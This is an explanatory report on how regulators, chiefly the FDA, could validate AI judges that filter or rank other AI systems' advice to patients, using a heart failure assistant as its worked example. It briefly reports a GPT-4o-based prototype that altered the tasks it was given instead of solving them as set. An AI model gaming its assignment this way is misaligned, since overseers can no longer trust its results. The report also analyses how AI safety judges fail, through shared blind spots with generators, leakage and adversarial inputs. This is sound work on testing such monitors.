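# Validating AI judges that filter or rank other AI systems' advice in regulated sectors

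## What an AI judge does and what a regulator has to decide

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, blocks or ranks the outputs of another AI system. Researchers also call it an automated evaluator or "LLM-as-a-judge", because most judges are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The system it assesses is the generator, and each output is a candidate. A judge can filter (block a candidate), rank (choose the best of several) or route (send the case to a human). In medicine, banking or insurance, each of these affects what advice a patient, clinician or customer reads.

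Medical device regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, have the most to offer anyone testing an AI judge, because a judge, like a diagnostic test, takes in a case and returns a verdict that is sometimes wrong. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have set a threshold that a judge must reach before it may filter or rank advice, so the method has to come from practices developed for scanners, blood tests and older kinds of software.

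### From case to verdict

An AI judge receives the case, one or more candidate pieces of advice, and a written set of criteria called a rubric. It returns a score, a verdict or a choice.

An AI assistant might draft replies to messages from people with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body. A patient writes that she has gained two kilograms since Sunday and that her ankles are swollen. The assistant drafts a friendly reply that advises less salt and suggests raising the matter at next month's appointment. Rapid weight gain is a standard warning sign of fluid build-up, so the draft is unsafe. The judge receives her message, the draft, whatever parts of her record the manufacturer supplies, and a rubric. The rubric's criteria might include whether the reply refers patients with urgent symptoms to a clinician and whether it changes a dose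 without a clinician's approval. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software holds the draft back. A ranking judge might instead receive four drafts and return the number of the best one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, mapped 134 studies of medical judges, whose tasks included scoring one output against a rubric, comparing two outputs, checking facts against a reference, and attaching a safety label. The typical judge is a general-purpose model with carefully written instructions, and 132 of the studies used this kind of prompt engineering. Eighteen combined several judgments into one, ten retrained the judge on evaluation data, and only six had the judge retrieve outside material such as guidelines or patient records. Whatever rubric it uses, a judge can't catch a reply that contradicts the heart failure patient's medication list unless it has access to that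 list.

AI judges may also favor the first answer in a pair, the longer answer, the more fluent one, or the one from a related model. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a judge for medical students' exams graded leniently until its instructions demanded stricter marking. In another, a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o altered the matching tasks it was given instead of solving them as set. The exam case means that a regulator has to treat the instructions as part of the product, because a judge with a reworded prompt is, for testing purposes, a different judge.

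### Two error rates and a worked example

For a judge, sensitivity is the share of unsafe candidates it blocks, and specificity is the share of acceptable candidates it passes. Both terms come from diagnostic testing, where a positive result means the test has found the disease. Here the judge tests for unsafe candidates, so a positive result is a block.

Suppose, here and wherever the heart failure assistant comes up again, that 2% of its drafts are unsafe, and that its judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These figures are inventions for the sake of illustration and describe no real product. Over 10,000 drafts they work out like this:

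| | Judge blocks | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable drafts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Without the judge, 200 unsafe replies would go out. With it, 20 do, and the unsafe share of what patients receive falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The judge also blocks 490 good replies, so nearly three in four blocks are false alarms. This doesn't mean the judge is bad. Unsafe drafts are so rare that the 5% of safe drafts it wrongly blocks outnumber the 90% of unsafe drafts it catches.

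If the judge returns a score instead of a verdict, someone has to choose the cut-off below which a draft is blocked. A stricter cut-off catches more unsafe drafts but also blocks more good ones. A manufacturer's sensitivity figure is therefore of little use without the cut-off and the specificity at that cut-off.

### Three positions for the same judge

The same model, with the same instructions and the same error rates, can sit in very different places.

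The mildest use of an AI judge is offline grading, where the judge marks a generator's answers to a fixed set of test cases and no patient is involved. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, works this way. The model under test writes the next reply in each of 5,000 medical conversations, and a second model scores the replies against a rubric (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025, *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*). OpenAI's o3 model had an average score of 0.60, the highest of those tested at the time.

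Averages are forgiving. Suppose that the heart failure judge grades 10,000 drafts offline. It flags 670 of them, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate of unsafe drafts. But anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion with a standard correction from epidemiology:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives 2%. The judge was wrong 510 times, but the final estimate is still right. The correction depends on the 90% and 95% figures holding for the generator under test. When they don't, the error carries over into the assessment of the generator, as Garcia and colleagues also point out. Even then, a clinician has time to reread a sample before anyone acts on the result.

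Errors in live selection can't be repaired this way, because the judge filters or ranks advice on its way to a real person, and a formula applied afterwards can't recall the 20 unsafe replies. If the judge is the last check, nobody reads those replies before the patient does. The 490 good drafts it blocks matter too. If a nurse writes a reply instead, the patient waits longer and the nurse spends time on it. If no reply goes out, a patient with swollen ankles hears nothing, which may be worse than a mediocre reply. Ranking also carries the risk that a judge required to choose the best of four drafts will pick one even when all four are dangerous, unless its designers let it reject them all.

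A regulator needs to know several things about a deployed AI judge that a single average error score on a test set doesn't show: which patients' messages lead to misses, how badly a missed reply could hurt someone, what happens to a blocked case, and whether the error rates will hold up next year.

In release selection, the judge compares versions of a generator, and the winner is released to all users. Errors at this stage can harm patients even though the judge, again, works through test cases with no patient present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new version of the heart failure generator produces 3% unsafe drafts instead of 2%, and that its mistakes are subtler, so the judge catches only half of them. Over 10,000 drafts, the judge flags 150 of the 300 unsafe ones and, at the same 95% specificity, 485 of the acceptable ones. The new version looks safer because it gets 635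 flags against the old version's 670, so the manufacturer releases it. If the same judge then filters the live replies, 150 unsafe ones per 10,000 get through, up from 20.

The correction formula does not help here, because the judge's sensitivity has changed along with the generator and nobody has measured the new value. The scenario is plausible. Li and colleagues warn that a judge and a generator from the same model family tend to share gaps in their knowledge, so the judge gives high marks to text with errors that neither model can recognize. A developer who repeatedly uses such a judge's scores to choose between versions may be selecting for mistakes that the judge cannot detect. Evidence for this position therefore has to cover differences between versions, including versions created after the judge was validated.

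### How widely judges are used

AI judges became much more common in healthcare research in about two years. Li and colleagues searched five databases for work published from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the studies that met their criteria, 7 were from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

The largest group, 54 studies (40.3%), used judges on clinical decision support, meaning outputs that bear on diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Another 28 dealt with clinical text such as notes and discharge summaries, and 24 with medical knowledge and question answering. Medical communication, where the heart failure assistant would belong, was the subject of 22 studies (16.4%), 17 of them on communication with patients. Of the 54 decision support studies, only 8 were about treatment and only 5 about clinical safety and quality.

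OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies (67.2%), though many studies used models from several companies. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most common single judge, used in 34 studies. This concentration makes it a more pressing problem that a judge may share the generator's gaps, at least where the generator is also an OpenAI model.

These are counts of papers, and most of the examples in the review are offline grading. The counts are good evidence that researchers trust judges enough to build studies on them, but weak evidence of how many clinics use a judge to screen AI advice before patients see it, and weaker still of whether doing so is safe. Where studies reported agreement with human experts as a simple rate, it ran from 0.66 to 0.96, a wide range for something that might hold back medical advice.

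### What FDA scientists listed in 2024

FDA researchers discussed AI judges in public before most of those papers existed. On November 20, 2024, two scientists from the agency's device laboratories spoke to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. Their slides, *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024), describe three ways to assess generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images.

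| Strategy | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: specific tasks, external test data, metrics fixed in advance | Practical and available; head-to-head comparison; large scale | Limited tasks and datasets; systems overfitted to the test |
| Expert evaluation: experts' annotations as the reference standard | Adaptable to new medical tasks; direct clinical relevance | Resource-intensive; subjective and highly variable |
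| Model-based evaluation: a model assesses the outputs, with human oversight | Augments human evaluation; scalable | Burdensome validation; inter-model leakage |

An AI judge is a form of model-based evaluation, which the slides define as including human oversight from the start. The drawback is "burdensome validation". People want a judge because expert review is slow and expensive, but checking whether the judge works requires comparing it with expert review. The judge saves time and money only later, if it can keep working after the expert review ends.

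The slides do not define "inter-model leakage". It most likely means that the judge and the generator share information that should be kept separate, such as training data, so the judge is no longer an independent check. If both models come from the same family and have the same gaps, the effect would be much the same.

Garcia and Badano also gave the example of a generative device that writes the "impression" of a radiology report, the short conclusion that follows the detailed findings. A radiologist and a model each evaluate the impression. Garcia and Badano asked whether the model's evaluation is non-inferior to the radiologist's, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, but their slide did not propose a margin.

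In their later article, which presents their own views and not FDA policy, Garcia and colleagues kept the same three strategies and expanded the lists of advantages and disadvantages. For model-based evaluation, they added low cost and real-time monitoring as advantages, and hallucinations (false output that looks plausible) and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) as disadvantages. They wrote that if an evaluator is used after a product's launch, its makers should already have shown that it adequately replicates human assessment, and should keep rechecking it. Based on the evidence they had, they saw judges as a complement to human evaluation and not a replacement.

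### Intended use, risk classes and routes to market

In the United States, what a manufacturer has to prove about a device depends first on its intended use. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the same advisory meeting and not official guidance, describes intended use as the product's general purpose or function. Evidence of it includes the product's labeling, its design and how the company distributes it. The indications for use are narrower and fall within the intended use. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue and might be indicated for making incisions in the cornea.

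Intended use also determines whether a product is a medical device. Software for purely administrative support of a clinic generally is not. Software that generates health reminders for patients with chronic diseases may be one, but the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements because the risk is low. The FDA concentrates its oversight on software that analyzes a particular patient's information and recommends a diagnosis or treatment, whether the recommendation goes to a professional or to the patient. It might therefore not enforce its requirements for an assistant that reminds people with heart failure to weigh themselves each morning, but it very probably would for one that tells a woman with swollen ankles what to do about them.

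Devices fall into three classes by risk. Class I carries the least potential for harm and Class III the most, and controls tighten on the way up. Class III includes devices that sustain life or that could present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists several routes to market, of which three matter here:

- **510(k)**, named after a section of the law, is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on the market.
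- **De Novo** is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for Class III devices and is the most stringent. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

The FDA authorized 1,430 AI devices up to the end of 2025, 1,376 of them through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Generative AI fits that route badly. A new device can't rely on an older one as its predicate if its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA thought generative AI would probably raise such questions when the older device doesn't use it, even if both have the same intended use.

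It is unclear how many generative devices the FDA has authorized. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that was generative. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that in June the company UpDoc had announced clearance for what it described as the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced the product to a 510(k) clearance of December 23, 2025, for insulin management in adults. Perhaps the FDA does not count UpDoc's product as generative because its 2024 definition covers only devices in which the generative model is integral to the output. The agency has yet to issue guidance on generative devices, though it took public comments on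 a discussion paper about them until October 19 (FDA, 2026).

Whatever the route, the FDA looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. That standard has no numerical threshold, so for the heart failure assistant, the FDA has to decide whether sending 20 unsafe replies and blocking 490 good ones per 10,000 drafts is acceptable for these patients and this use. The decision also depends on facts outside the judge, such as who handles the blocked messages, how quickly they do so, and what replies patients got before the clinic had an assistant.

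## Defining the judge's intended use and risk

Before weighing an AI judge's error rates, a regulator in the United States must determine whether the judge is legally a medical device in its own right, part of a larger device, or software that falls outside device law.

Whether a judge is a medical device depends largely on where it is used. A judge that grades a generator's answers offline gives no advice about any patient, so it is probably not a device, although a manufacturer that cites its grades in an application has to show the FDA that the grades are valid. A judge inside the heart failure assistant is part of the assistant. A judge sold separately, for clinics to place in front of whichever assistant they have bought, would have its own intended use and could be a device by itself.

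### The exclusion for clinical decision support

In December 2016 Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, including some software for clinical decision support. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them to escape device regulation:

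1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a stream of sensor readings.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

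The heart failure assistant fails because it writes to patients. According to the FDA (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A judge that selects those recommendations probably can't be treated separately from the assistant.

Suppose the clinic changes the design so that a nurse reads each reply before it goes out. Nurses count as health professionals under the guidance, so the judge might now meet all four criteria.

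The patient's message and medication list are ordinary medical information. Her weight is a little harder to classify, because the FDA treats a single reading as information and near-continuous readings as a pattern, with a continuum between them. In its examples, hourly pulse and oxygen readings are a pattern. Another example is software that uses daily readings from heart failure patients' wearables. The FDA objects to that software on other grounds, not for using a pattern, so a daily weight would probably be acceptable.

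The judge's other input is the draft reply, which does not fit the guidance well. The FDA interprets "other medical information" as material that someone has independently verified as accurate and reliable. The draft does not meet that description, because the clinic wants the judge to check it. A manufacturer could argue that the draft is instead information about a patient, of the sort that nurses and patients discuss every day. None of the examples in the guidance involves one AI system checking another, so it is unclear whether the draft qualifies.

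Ranking raises a different problem because the FDA accepts software that offers a professional several options or a prioritized list, but not software that issues a specific directive. A judge that shows the nurse four ranked drafts produces something like a prioritized list. If it shows her only the top draft, it reduces four options to one. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It gives examples of such cases but no general test for them, and a judge's preference for one draft is poor evidence that the other three were inappropriate.

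### Reviewing a choice among drafts that nobody sees

Independent review is the hardest criterion for a judge to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, how developers built and validated the algorithm, and what is known or missing about the particular patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the decisions it supports are not urgent, but the FDA still considers it a device, partly because the professional can't tell which variables influenced the recommendations.

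An AI judge has that problem and a worse one, because the nurse never sees the drafts it discards. She can compare a draft it passes with the patient's record, but she can't check the decision to pass that draft and discard another. If the judge blocks a draft and nothing replaces it, she doesn't know there was anything to review.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on an automated system. It distinguishes between following incorrect advice and failing to act because nothing prompted the person to. Blocking a draft without telling the nurse can lead to the second error, because the nurse sees no draft about swollen ankles and assumes that nobody has written in about them.

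The manufacturer could show her the blocked drafts along with the judge's reasons. But a language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may be persuasive without giving the real cause of the verdict. She would be better served by seeing the criterion each draft broke, the sentence that broke it, and the relevant line of the patient's record. She would then be reading all 10,000 drafts, though, and the judge would only be helping her sort them. That may be the only version of a live judge with a good claim to the exclusion.

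Even the sorting aid has to avoid urgent work, because the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review criterion. The professional is unlikely to have enough time to check it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 revision removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the criterion on recommendations, and added wording on urgency and automation to the discussion of independent review. In two of the FDA's examples, both on heart failure, software that lists treatment options by disease stage, following clinical guidelines, can stay outside device law. Software that predicts hospitalization from daily readings can't, because it gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions. A judge that looks for missed signs of fluid build-up is closer to the software that predicts hospitalization.

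### Products with several functions

The assistant may also book appointments and send reminders. The FDA regulates software function by function, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. By law, the agency cannot regulate the non-device functions as devices, but it can assess how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the device functions.

A manufacturer could describe a judge as harmless. Suppose the assistant has a second judge that checks only tone and blocks drafts that sound alarming, including one that reads "Go to the emergency department now." Even if the manufacturer calls this judge an editorial tool, the FDA could examine how it affects the advice.

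### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that suggests a way to assess the risk of these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it contains no requirements for manufacturers to meet or reviewers to cite. According to the agency's page for the paper, it also proposes no change in policy, does not set out what evidence the FDA expects in applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

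Formal policy may be years away. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until then, policy developed through decisions on individual products.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

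Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score doesn't direct action, but telling someone to seek emergency care does. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy has limited consequences. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

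The FDA looks at the substance of an output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive doesn't make it less directive. It would assess realistic conversations over several turns, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do. A judge that checks one reply at a time could pass every reply in such a conversation. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients should rank higher on the consequence axis, since patients are less able to check what it tells them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this resembles the independent-review criterion in the decision support exclusion, although the two frameworks don't match exactly.

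Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices that covers both the probability and the severity of harm. More independence means less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to hurt someone. But the grid doesn't measure how often the software is wrong, so a judge with 90% sensitivity and one with 50% occupy the same square if they do the same job.

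The FDA would evaluate the finished product that users see, not an "isolated subcomponent", according to the paper's text as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This makes sense for patients, who only use the finished product, but it could hide a weak judge. An assistant with no judge and a generator that makes unsafe drafts only 0.2% of the time would do as well as the heart failure assistant does with its judge. The two products would perform differently once someone replaced the generator, so a regulator needs the judge's own error rates as well as the whole product's results.

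### A filter, a ranker and a router on the grid

A judge's level of independence is debatable because it doesn't advise anyone. If the assistant and its judge count as one function, that function gives patients action-directing information, because the patient still decides what to do. If the judge counts separately, it is autonomous, because it releases or withholds replies without human review. The table below treats the judge separately. These placements are an interpretation and do not come from the FDA.

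| Judge's job | Independence | If the judge accepts a dangerous draft | If the judge rejects a good draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter; passed drafts go straight to patients | Autonomous | The patient may follow bad advice | The patient waits for a nurse or hears nothing |
| Ranker; the winner goes straight to the patient | Autonomous | The patient receives it, perhaps because all four were bad | The patient receives a worse reply |
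| Ranker; a nurse sees all four drafts in order | Action-directing | The nurse may trust the top draft | The nurse can still choose it |
| Router; a nurse takes some cases and the rest get automatic replies | Supervised for cases sent to the nurse, autonomous for the rest | The patient gets a reply that no nurse has read | The nurse's queue grows and urgent cases wait |

The nurse supervises only the cases that the router sends her. The router's dangerous errors are the cases it should send but doesn't, and nobody supervises those. A filter that sends blocked drafts to a nurse has the same problem, because she doesn't see the drafts it wrongly lets through. Having a human involved therefore doesn't show that the router is the safest of the three jobs.

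All of these jobs rank high on the consequence axis for heart failure because a missed warning sign can lead to hospitalization or death. Their exact rank depends partly on the good advice the judge withholds. Innolitics reports that the FDA would count both too little and too much escalation as errors, so a system that sends everyone to the emergency department also causes harm. A ranker that always prefers the most cautious draft could have the same effect, even with a reasonable generator.

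Withholding good advice can do more harm than sending unsafe advice. Suppose that one in ten of the 490 acceptable drafts the heart failure judge blocks, or 49 drafts, correctly tells the patient to get help the same day. In a clinic where a nurse picks up blocked drafts within the hour, those patients lose at most an hour. In a clinic where the judge is just as accurate but nobody picks up the drafts, 49 people who needed help that day hear nothing, more than twice the 20 who receive an unsafe reply.

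### Objections to the grid and the case for it

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave competing advice. One of the more detailed came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports the idea of two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either. It agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a directive less directive, but it wants criteria and worked examples for what counts as directive.

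The Chamber is right about this, at least for judges. A filter for patient messages can be classified as "action-directing" or "autonomous" depending on whether one looks at the assistant or the judge, and two honest manufacturers could classify it differently.

The Chamber also worries that small differences in placement will lead to large differences in regulatory burden, and that companies will therefore design products around the category lines. It doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial classification system alongside the legal one, and it asks the FDA to determine whether a function is a device at all before applying the grid. Covington finds the same gaps, noting that the paper does not explain which functions are devices, how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the regions relate to Classes I to III.

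The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". The FDA's paper suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standardized tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. The Chamber argues that this implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers to test the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. Testing by task is clearly better for an AI judge, because a model that knows a lot about cardiology may still miss unsafe drafts from a generator that has the same gaps. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the FDA would also match the evaluation to the device's intended use.

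The Chamber's remaining objection is to any presumption that software for patients is riskier. It would instead look at how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. That is a good test for judges. Under it, a judge that sorts drafts for a nurse ranks as low risk, while a filter whose passed drafts go straight to a woman with swollen ankles ranks as high risk.

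Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. State law governs the practice of medicine in the US, so more than one regulator may take an interest in such devices. Arnold & Porter considers it an open question whether the framework would need new legislation. Lenz thinks the ideas about evidence before launch fit existing processes, while those about controls after launch may need new authority. If that's right, a regulator could, under current law, ask for most of the evidence on a judge's accuracy.

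The FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but according to the paper, generative AI may have too wide a range of both for this to be practical. Testers therefore need a way to decide where to concentrate, and the framework's grid directs them to what the software does and how badly an error could hurt someone, regardless of the underlying technology. Sharif Vakili, the chief executive of UpDoc, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or bad actors and a reactive crackdown. His point about a patchwork is fair, though UpDoc has an obvious interest in clear federal rules.

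For AI judges, the grid is useful mainly as a list of questions the manufacturer must answer about who sees a verdict, who can overrule it, and what a mistake in each direction would do. It doesn't yet give regulators a reliable way to decide from the answers how much evidence to require.

### Writing an intended-use statement that someone can test

Those answers belong in the intended-use statement. A vague one for the heart failure judge might read:

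> The judge uses advanced AI to help ensure that messages to heart failure patients are safe and appropriate.

No result could contradict this. It doesn't define "safe", and "help ensure" is compatible with any error rate. A testable version is longer:

> The judge is part of the heart failure assistant. It checks each draft reply to a text message from an adult with diagnosed heart failure, using the message, the patient's current medication list and weights recorded in the past 30 days. It blocks a draft that (a) fails to advise same-day contact with a clinician when the patient reports a warning sign on the clinic's list, or (b) starts, stops or changes a medicine without a clinician's order. Passed drafts go to the patient with no human review. Blocked drafts go to a nurse, who replies to the patient within one hour. When no nurse is on duty, the patient immediately receives a fixed message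 with instructions for urgent care. The judge does not write or edit replies, and does not handle messages that contain photographs.

Testers use the description of the patients to choose whose messages to sample, and clinicians use the two blocking rules to label the test cases. Testers also use the list of inputs to decide what to supply, and what to remove to see what happens when a medication list is missing. At 1,000 messages a day, the judge would send the nurse 67 drafts, and a trial can measure whether she answers them within the hour.

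The statement also shows what the judge doesn't cover. A draft that tells the patient to drink plenty of water could harm someone with heart failure who has to limit fluids. It breaks neither rule, so the judge could pass it and still work as specified. The manufacturer then has to add a rule or show that something else catches such drafts. With the vague statement, this gap might have gone unnoticed until a patient was harmed.

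Lenz criticizes the discussion paper for not discussing how manufacturers should write design requirements for generative AI. A product's acceptance criteria come from these requirements, and Lenz suggests that the question of how to write them should come before the questions about risk.

### UpDoc and the use of fixed rules

UpDoc, the insulin product whose maker says it uses language models, shows how much a narrow intended use can achieve. According to the FDA's record, software calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's clinician. This is stricter than having a language model propose a dose and fixed rules check it.

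FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies UpDoc, a product for adults with type 2 diabetes, as a drug dose calculator. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment method and the blood glucose targets. The patient can use voice or text to tell a "Conversation Service" about glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The cloud software, which also contains a separate "Clinical Service", computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. Any later change under UpDoc's authorized change plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

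The product summary published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025) describes further limits. A dose can't change by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise. UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't list, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company did no clinical testing and relied on tests of the software, its cybersecurity and how well people could use it.

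Innolitics' analysis of the clearance notes that the public record does not identify a language model, so the model's exact role is partly guesswork. Innolitics infers that it turns conversation into structured facts and passes them to the dosing software. If so, the main danger is that the model gets a fact wrong, rather than that it invents a dose. For example, a patient might say that her glucose is 180 and the software might record 118. With a target range of 80 to 130, the calculator would then treat a high reading as normal, even if its arithmetic was correct.

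UpDoc also shows that the grid alone doesn't determine how much evidence the FDA requires. The discussion paper ranks advice on adjusting insulin as high in consequence, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, with an older insulin calculator as its predicate and no clinical study. The clinician's plan and a fixed calculation constrain UpDoc's advice, so a study of open-ended advice would have had little to examine. The heart failure judge, by contrast, has to assess free text, and the manufacturer can't list in advance every sentence that a generator might write.

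The manufacturer could still borrow part of UpDoc's design. Fixed rules could send a case to the nurse whenever recorded weight rises by more than the clinic's limit or a message mentions swelling or breathlessness, regardless of how the judge rates the draft. The judge would then have fewer dangerous cases to decide alone, and the manufacturer could narrow its intended use accordingly. The judge would still have to handle cases these rules miss, such as a patient who hasn't weighed herself and writes only that her shoes no longer fit.

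## Establishing the right answers: the reference standard

Calculating the heart failure judge's 90% sensitivity requires knowing which drafts are unsafe. In a real test, people have to decide this for each draft, and their mistakes affect the judge's score. Diagnostic medicine has the same problem with blood tests and scans, and FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains how to handle it. The guidance predates language models, but FDA still lists it as final. Although it covers diagnostic tests with two possible results and not AI judges, its statistics also apply to a judge that either blocks or passes a draft.

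### When a manufacturer may claim accuracy

Under the definition the FDA adopted, a reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. It sorts people by whether they have the condition, without using the result of the test under study. It can combine several methods, including clinical follow-up, as long as the standard includes the rule for combining them. It doesn't have to be perfect. Opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what counts as "best available".

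The FDA's advice depends on what the manufacturer has to work with:

1. If a reference standard exists, use it on representative subjects and report sensitivity and specificity.
2. If it exists but is impractical for everyone, use it on a subset and adjust the estimates accordingly.
3. If none exists, find out whether an expert panel can construct one, ideally before anyone collects a sample.
4. If that fails, compare the new test with whatever method there is, and report only how well the two agree.

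In the last case, the arithmetic is the same but the measures have different names. Positive percent agreement is the share of the older method's positives that are also positive on the new test, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. The FDA insists on the different names because two tests can agree and both be wrong. A new test that is better than the old method will agree with it poorly, and no statistical technique can distinguish this from a bad new test disagreeing with a good old method.

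The FDA also discourages relying on overall agreement alone. In one of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older method on 96.5% of 572 people, but one has a positive percent agreement of 97.6% and the other 67.8%.

Under these rules, a manufacturer whose labels came from one nurse could report that the judge blocked 90% of the drafts she called unsafe, but not that it had 90% sensitivity. Researchers who study judges are often less strict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates judges' sensitivity and specificity by treating people's preferences between chatbot answers as ground truth. That is reasonable for predicting which answer people prefer, but people can prefer an answer that would hurt them.

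### Why rechecking only the disagreements biases the result

The FDA works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have a condition. A new test detects 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The investigators don't know this, because they have compared the test only with an older, imperfect method. The last two columns below show the true condition status, which the investigators can't see.

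| New test | Older method | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two methods disagree about nine people, so the investigators check those nine with a proper reference standard. The new test is right about eight of them. The investigators correct the older method's results for those eight, which raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. Sensitivity calculated from the corrected table would be 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, but the true figure is 86.3%.

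The mistake was not rechecking the 211 people about whom both methods agreed. Both methods were wrong about seven of them, including six who had the condition. Rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the agreement, and the FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would raise it.

Developers of AI judges could easily recheck only the disagreements without meaning to bias the result. Suppose a judge blocks a draft that a clinician had labeled acceptable. Someone asks her to look again, she sees the problem and changes the label, and the judge's score goes up. Nobody asks her to reread the drafts that she and the judge both passed. The FDA's alternative is to recheck both the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. If the sample covers a tenth of the drafts that both passed, each unsafe draft found in it counts as ten.

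### The reading center behind IDx-DR

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). It was the first AI system the agency authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices.

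Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. A certified photographer then took a better set in stereo with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also scanned the retina's thickness. These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded retinopathy for clinical trials. Three experienced readers graded the photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority decided the grade. Neither the readers nor the photographers knew the software's results.

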